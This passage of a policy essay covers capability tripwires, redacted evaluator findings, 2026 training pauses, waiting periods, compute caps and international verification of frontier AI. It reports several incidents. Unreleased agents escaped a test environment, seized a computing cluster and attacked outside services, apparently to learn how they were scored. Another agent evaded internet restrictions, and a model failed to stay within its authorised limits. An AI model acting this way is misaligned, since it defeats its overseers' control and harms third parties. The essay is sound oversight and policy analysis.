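The companies have some reason to worry about leaks. METR disclosed two security incidents in August, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the intruders reached no sensitive information. But a company could address this risk by providing secure offices and computers, as Anthropic has, without controlling the evaluators' conclusions. To keep those conclusions independent, someone other than the developer should choose the evaluator for a tripwire.

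### What a redacted finding is worth

Redactions do little harm when the conclusion does not depend on the removed material. After METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR listed what METR had removed, including details of an assurance checklist and some long extracts from the model's reasoning. He said that none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions or tone. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, likewise stated that the redacted material was not important to its conclusions except where the text noted otherwise.

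METR's November report on the pace of progress at Anthropic grew out of an earlier arrangement than the one for embedded evaluators. Anthropic could redact anything in it, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The company cut most of the key evidence from METR's draft of about 100 pages, and METR could only describe its access and state which findings relied on the missing material. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR admitted the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check.

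A finding published without its evidence is about as credible as the evaluator who reports it. Suppose a reader starts with a 30 percent belief that a company has crossed a threshold. If the reader thinks the evaluator would announce a crossing 80 percent of the time when there is one and 20 percent of the time when there isn't, the announcement raises that belief to 63 percent. A second reader who starts with the same belief but trusts the evaluator less, and estimates 60 and 40 percent instead, would rise only to 39 percent. If the evidence were published, both readers could judge the finding itself.

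Redaction also distorts later debate about a result. Rodriguez reports that the philosopher Toby Ord questioned METR's result by offering another explanation for the rise in benchmark scores. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part Anthropic hadn't redacted. Ord could criticise only the evidence he could see, and readers had to take Shlegeris's reply on trust because they couldn't examine the rest. The economist Karthik Tadepalli partly tested the result against public data and was convinced, but most redacted findings can't be checked this way.

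A tripwire based on test scores needs far fewer redactions than a report on research methods. The evaluator can publish the number of tasks, the number of successes, the set-up, the invalid attempts and the verdict without revealing how the developer trained the model. The tasks should stay secret, but a second evaluator, also chosen by someone other than the developer, could inspect them and the full results, then publish whether it agrees with the verdict.

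## What follows when a threshold is crossed, and who enforces it

Once an evaluator confirms that a model has reached a threshold, the developer has to change what it is doing, and the right change depends on where the danger comes from. Restricting public access addresses most of the risk from novices who want to make a weapon, but little of the risk from a model that automates research inside the company.

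### Six responses

| Response | What it stops | What keeps running | What could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| More testing | At most, the next release | Everything else | A valid result below the alarm level |
| Tighter security | Work that doesn't meet the new rules | Work that does | Outside experts try to steal the model and fail |
| Restricted release | Public access to the dangerous abilities | Internal use and access for vetted customers | Safeguards withstand an agreed set of attacks |
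| Waiting period | Use of a new model to build its successors | Research with older models, safety work, sales | A fixed date |
| Cap on research compute | Experiments and training beyond the cap | Smaller-scale research, service to customers | An agreed safety milestone |
| Halt to training | All training of more capable models | Existing products | An independent verdict that the safeguards are sufficient |

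Restricting release could widen the gap between a company's internal models and those available to the public. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, warns that a growing gap could give the company a large degree of economic power, or an advantage in areas such as hacking and persuasion.

A stronger response allows a later alarm. In the earlier example, where the danger level was 160 hours, the alarm had to sound at 34 hours. Suppose the developer capped its research compute as soon as a test revealed the crossing, and this stretched the doubling time from four months to eight. The horizon would then grow by a factor of 2.8 instead of 4.8 before the response was complete, and an alarm at 57 hours would be early enough. With an immediate halt to training, the alarm could wait until 95 hours, but a false alarm would be much more disruptive.

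Developers should decide what will end a restriction before it begins. A fixed end date is simple, but the model may still be dangerous on that date. A safety milestone avoids this problem, provided someone other than the developer decides whether the developer has reached it.

### Pledges to pause

Anthropic's early policies committed it to pausing if its safeguards fell behind its models. It dropped this pledge in February 2026. Transformer reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused, less careful rivals would set the pace of development.

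OpenAI's framework has had a similar exception since 2025. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) explains that OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions are useful, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

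Critics answer that a pledge with such an exception binds nobody. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* calls an earlier Anthropic promise to slow down only if every rival did the same "a pledge that never has to be kept".

The companies are right that a developer that pauses alone is at a disadvantage. As 80,000 Hours notes, it can lose customers, investors and researchers to its rivals every week. But this is a better argument for a law that binds every developer, or for a response that hurts the company less than a full pause, than for removing the obligation. Anthropic later delayed its training without waiting for its rivals, which suggests that its original pledge was possible to keep, at least for short pauses.

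### What caused the pauses of 2026

In July 2026, several instances of unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of an internal test environment. According to IFP, they took over one of OpenAI's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them.

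OpenAI paused some of its training the following month, and reports differ on why. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) links the pause to a model's escape from its test environment, while 80,000 Hours links the delay of OpenAI's biggest training run to the discovery that Astra was extremely good at hacking. Both probably mattered, since the company was strengthening its security for both reasons. 80,000 Hours also reports that safety testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and that the company released it anyway.

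In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India. Reuters reported later that month that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

On November 30, Anthropic announced that it was moving the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company also paused general release of new frontier models. Dario Amodei said that no safety incident prompted the training delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory by January.

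The company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and compliance, and that more than 100 other employees would follow. Anthropic also began training sensitive models on isolated clusters. But smaller-scale research continued, which will make up for some of the delay.

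| Action | What prompted it | Did a capability threshold cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI restricts internal work with Astra (August 7) | It could not rule out the "Critical" level for cyberattacks | Yes |
| OpenAI pauses some training (August) | The escape from the test environment and Astra's hacking ability | Partly |
| OpenAI pauses training again (September) | An agent evaded internet restrictions | No |
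| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Poor results in alignment tests | No |
| Anthropic delays pretraining (November) | A decision to raise its security and alignment standards | Apparently not |
| Anthropic adopts a 14-day waiting period (November) | A voluntary trial of a rule it wants in law | Apparently not |

The timing supports the verdict on Anthropic's training delay. According to Tech Trenches, the company's October 26 prospectus already disclosed a delay of more than a month, two weeks before Anthropic concluded that it had met its threshold for automated research. That conclusion therefore cannot have caused the original decision to delay, though worry about the pace of progress may well have contributed to both.

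Only the August 7 restrictions clearly followed from a capability threshold. Thresholds can still be useful, because most of the other events revealed a different problem. An agent that ignores its limits may be no more capable than one that respects them, so a capability test can miss the danger. Developers should set a separate trigger for incidents. For example, if an agent reaches an outside system without permission, the developer could be required to stop all similar runs until it finds and fixes the cause.

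Outsiders also have trouble checking voluntary pauses. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Tech Trenches accepts that the company probably did move a date, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. An outside evaluator could verify the pause by confirming the planned and actual dates.

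### How much a waiting period slows progress

Amodei proposes that Congress impose a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days on new frontier models with significantly greater capabilities. During this period, a company could not use the model to make future models more capable. A qualified agency could extend the period substantially. The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. Anthropic's voluntary version lasts 14 days.

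A waiting period delays progress by less than its own length, because researchers keep working with the previous model. If the wait lasts *w* days and the new model makes research *s* times as fast as the old one does, the next generation arrives later by

delay = *w* × (1 − 1/*s*)

as long as the wait ends before the next generation is finished. If the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, a 75-day wait causes a delay of 25 days. If it makes research five times as fast, the delay is 60 days. A waiting period therefore slows progress most when new models speed up research most, and nobody has to measure the acceleration for this to happen.

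The delays add up over several generations. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives estimates from a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

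The estimates for the longer wait assume that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. They are also medians of very wide ranges. By the same method, Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

These delays are short compared with the time Amodei hopes to gain. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow down so that risk prevention can keep up. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* quotes him saying that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. If delays grow roughly in proportion to the waiting period, postponing the full automation of AI research by one year would require waiting 12 to 18 months. Experts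 at the workshop on automated AI research thought that most safety practices need more than two years of preparation, so a two-month delay would provide less than a tenth of the time needed.

The proposed rule could also be easy to evade, because it covers only models with "significantly" greater capabilities. Suppose a regulator treats a gain of five points on a capability index as significant, and a company improves its model by four points a month. If the regulator compares each version with the one before it, the company never has to wait. The regulator should instead compare each version with the last model that completed a waiting period. The second improvement would then trigger a wait, because the total gain would be eight points.

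Anthropic exempts alignment, security and other safety work from its 14-day wait. Tech Trenches objects that the company decides for itself what counts as safety work. The exemption is still worth having because a new model might help find its own flaws, but an evaluator inside the company should decide disputed cases.

Even a short wait helps if testers use the time. The earlier sample clause allows two weeks for a full test, so a 14-day wait would be just long enough to get the result before the model contributes to its successor. The wait should end only when the test is complete and the result is acceptable.

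### Blocking powers or compute caps

Amodei also wants the government to be able to block a model's release, training or internal use when the risk to the public is unacceptable. He would require a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports this power but doubts that any process can avoid disputed judgements while the science of risk assessment is so weak.

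The AI Futures Project would rather cap the total compute each company uses for AI research and development, including all its experiments and training. The compute thresholds now in law count the operations used to train a single model. A cap would have applied to the development of GPT-5 even though its final training run was small, and inspectors would not have to decide whether any particular model was dangerous.

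An effective cap would have to include the agents that do research inside the company. Their work is inference, just like answering a customer's question, so a company could otherwise move much of its research outside the cap by relabelling it. Inspectors would need to know both how many chips there were and what each large group of them was doing.

A cap also slows progress less than its size suggests. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that each step in capability requires several times more compute than the last. If each step takes three times as much, a company that gives up half its research compute loses about 0.6 of a step. Better algorithms would then recover some of that loss. A METR employee, speaking personally and quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks efficiency gains account for a very large part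 of the recent acceleration. A regulator would therefore have to lower the cap regularly to keep the pace constant.

Compute caps and capability thresholds can work together, with the threshold triggering the cap. A government could leave research compute alone until a model reaches the alarm level, then cap it until the safeguards are ready. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, rather than wait for a trigger, while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown. His position makes sense if making advanced AI safe will take many years, as he believes, but a tripwire would appeal more to people who doubt the danger.

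### Redirecting research instead of stopping it

IFP's plan responded to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research. IFP thinks the risks are uncertain but serious enough to prepare for. It proposes that experts specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a company exceeded a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move staff and compute to other work.

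The resources could be used to serve customers and build new applications, or to make AI models safer and society better prepared. AI might still improve much faster than it does today, and people would get more use out of existing models. IFP also worries that a government with no plan would react badly to a crisis, perhaps by banning new data centres, which would slow safety research and useful applications as well.

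The plan is attractive because companies could earn money from the resources they move. But this also weakens it, since a company could later spend that money on more chips for research. IFP leaves the thresholds to further analysis. Incentives are also weaker than an obligation, because a company that expected a decisive lead from automated research might forgo them. Redirecting resources would therefore work best as the first response to an alarm, followed by a compulsory cap if the company's research continued to accelerate.

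### OpenAI's proposed limits

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* a few hours after Amodei's essay appeared. The proposal argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and UA.News describes those limits as flexible. OpenAI presents them as a starting point for shared standards, so unless governments adopted them, each developer would have to enforce them on itself.

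In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist had already suggested setting such limits by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (Pachocki, 2026). A model that typically gives the correct next token a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and a lower score means better prediction. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* reports that Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit and not to cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. This would settle in advance what ends the restriction, which most of the 2026 pauses did not do.

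Perplexity has one clear advantage over training compute because it also falls when developers find more efficient methods. But Pachocki acknowledges that it does not capture the large gains from reasoning, and that developers use different test data. There is also an unknown limit to how predictable text can be. As models approach it, smaller improvements in perplexity will bring larger jumps in ability.

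thezvi notes that OpenAI's own chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 might therefore have missed most of the progress in between. Perplexity could give an early warning when pretraining improves, but a tripwire would also need tests of the finished model.

### Would slowing down help China or the largest companies?

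President Trump has rejected a slowdown, arguing that it would let China catch up. The Chinese government called the American proposals "fearmongering", according to TechRadar.

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work. They learn from American models' outputs, reuse methods that American companies have proved, and benefit from leaked ideas. If American companies released their models six months later, Chinese developers would lose roughly six months of new models to learn from, so the gap might barely change. A cap on research compute would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

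The objection is weak against a short waiting period but strong against a long halt by one country. If Chinese developers did not slow down at all, the two-month delay that Lifland expects from a 60-to-90-day wait would use up about a third of the American lead, and the delay of up to five months for broader automation would use up about three-quarters. Lifland accepts that a halt of several years would use up all of it unless China stopped too.

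In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that incumbents with large legal teams would write the rules and shut out newcomers, and that nobody would control the officials with the power to stop a model.

A waiting period for models that advance the frontier would mostly slow the leading companies, so if anything it should help their competitors. Licensing and audits are more likely to entrench incumbents, because a small company pays nearly as much for them as a large one does. The point about officials is harder to answer. Fist, Khan and colleagues share part of the concern in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, and advise against creating a regulator that could easily end up concentrating power in a few companies. A published threshold with a fixed response leaves officials less room for favouritism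 than a general power to block dangerous models.

### An annex to the sample clause

The earlier sample clause refers to an annex of measures that take effect when a model reaches the alarm level of 30 hours. Like the clause, the following annex is only an illustration.

1. Use in research. For 90 days after the verdict, the developer may use the model only for safety and security work. The tester decides disputed cases.
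2. Security. The developer moves the model's weights to an isolated cluster. An outside team then spends a month trying to steal a dummy file stored in the same way.
3. Monitoring. The tester stages 60 violations by agents, without warning the staff who monitor them. The company's systems must stop at least 57.
4. Research compute. Until the developer has passed the security and monitoring tests, it may use no more compute for AI research than it averaged over the previous three months. This includes compute for agents that do research.
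5. Halt. The developer stops training more capable models if it has not passed both tests within six months, or if any of its models reaches the danger level of 160 hours before it has passed them.
6. Resumption. The cap and any halt end when the tester certifies that the developer has passed both tests. The developer may appeal to a regulator, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal.

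The pass mark of 57 is a judgement, and attackers may be more inventive than testers. But anyone who read the annex could tell whether the developer should be training models on a given day, which was not possible with the pauses of 2026.

### What the law can require now

The European Commission has the strongest powers. Under the EU AI Act, it can demand information about a general-purpose model, evaluate the model and require the provider to reduce a systemic risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or order its withdrawal, and fine the provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies that sign the Code of Practice promise to proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable by their own criteria. The Commission's powers mainly concern models on the EU market, so they are much less useful against a model that an American company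 uses only for its own research.

California can enforce a developer's own promises. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer that fails to follow its published framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. So if a developer promises in its framework to pause at a certain threshold, failing to pause breaks the law. But the developer writes the framework and can change it, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The penalty is small compared with the cost of computing for a training run of 10^26 operations, which is roughly $70 million. New York's RAISE Act will work in much the same way from January 2027, with fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

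A company can also keep its strictest promises out of its legally enforceable framework. As thezvi points out, Anthropic's compliance framework for SB 53 is separate from its scaling policy, which contains the threshold for automated research that the company met in November. A legislature could close this gap by requiring developers to include every published capability threshold, and the response to it, in the enforceable framework.

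The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 is voluntary and gives no official the power to stop a training run. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) credits the accord with advocating steps similar to his proposal for evaluators inside companies.

Anthropic began asking for a stronger federal law before its own delay. *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (Axios, 2026) reported that in June Amodei called for mandatory tests covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. His November essay adds risk assessments whenever a company begins training a frontier model or using one internally, which would cover models that state laws and release tests can miss. thezvi supports these requirements but doubts that reports and audits will have much effect unless the law specifies who judges them and what happens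 after a bad result. A tripwire would specify those consequences.

A federal law could also weaken existing protections by overriding state rules. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* opposes this unless the federal law is at least as strong as the company's own proposal. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they complied with the law. Liability gives a company a reason to act before a regulator does, but compensation is of little use after a catastrophe larger than the company could pay for.

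Trump opposes slowing down, so a federal speed limit looks unlikely soon. In the meantime, companies could adopt a common waiting period, with the same outside evaluators checking all of them.

### What an international agreement would have to verify

The United States and China have begun to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. IFP recommends using their talks to prepare shared guidelines for managing rapid gains in capability and ways to verify an agreement. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* describes the AI Futures Project's much more ambitious "Plan A", in which the two countries would pause frontier research for a couple of years. Semafor finds the plan's safeguards against cheating rather far-fetched and doubts that political leaders would cooperate so readily.

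A halt to large training runs would be the easiest response to verify. A ten-week run of 10^26 operations would need 53,000 A100 chips. At 400 watts each, they would draw about 21 megawatts, so the site would be hard for a country to hide. But newer chips need less power for the same work, and a developer could spread a run over several smaller sites, so inspectors would also have to track chip sales and count the chips in known data centres. IFP proposes that government and industry build a fully verifiable data centre to test verification methods, and that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor compute without the monitored country's help.

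A cap on research compute would require more intrusive inspections, because developers can use the same chips to train a model, run experiments or answer customers' questions. Inspectors would have to tell these uses apart without learning commercial or military secrets.

A waiting period would be harder still to check from outside, since a breach might only involve researchers choosing a newer model to write their code. Detecting it would require access to the company's internal records, which neither government is likely to give the other's inspectors. So although the mildest restrictions on research are the easiest for a country to adopt, its rivals would have the most trouble trusting that it was following them.
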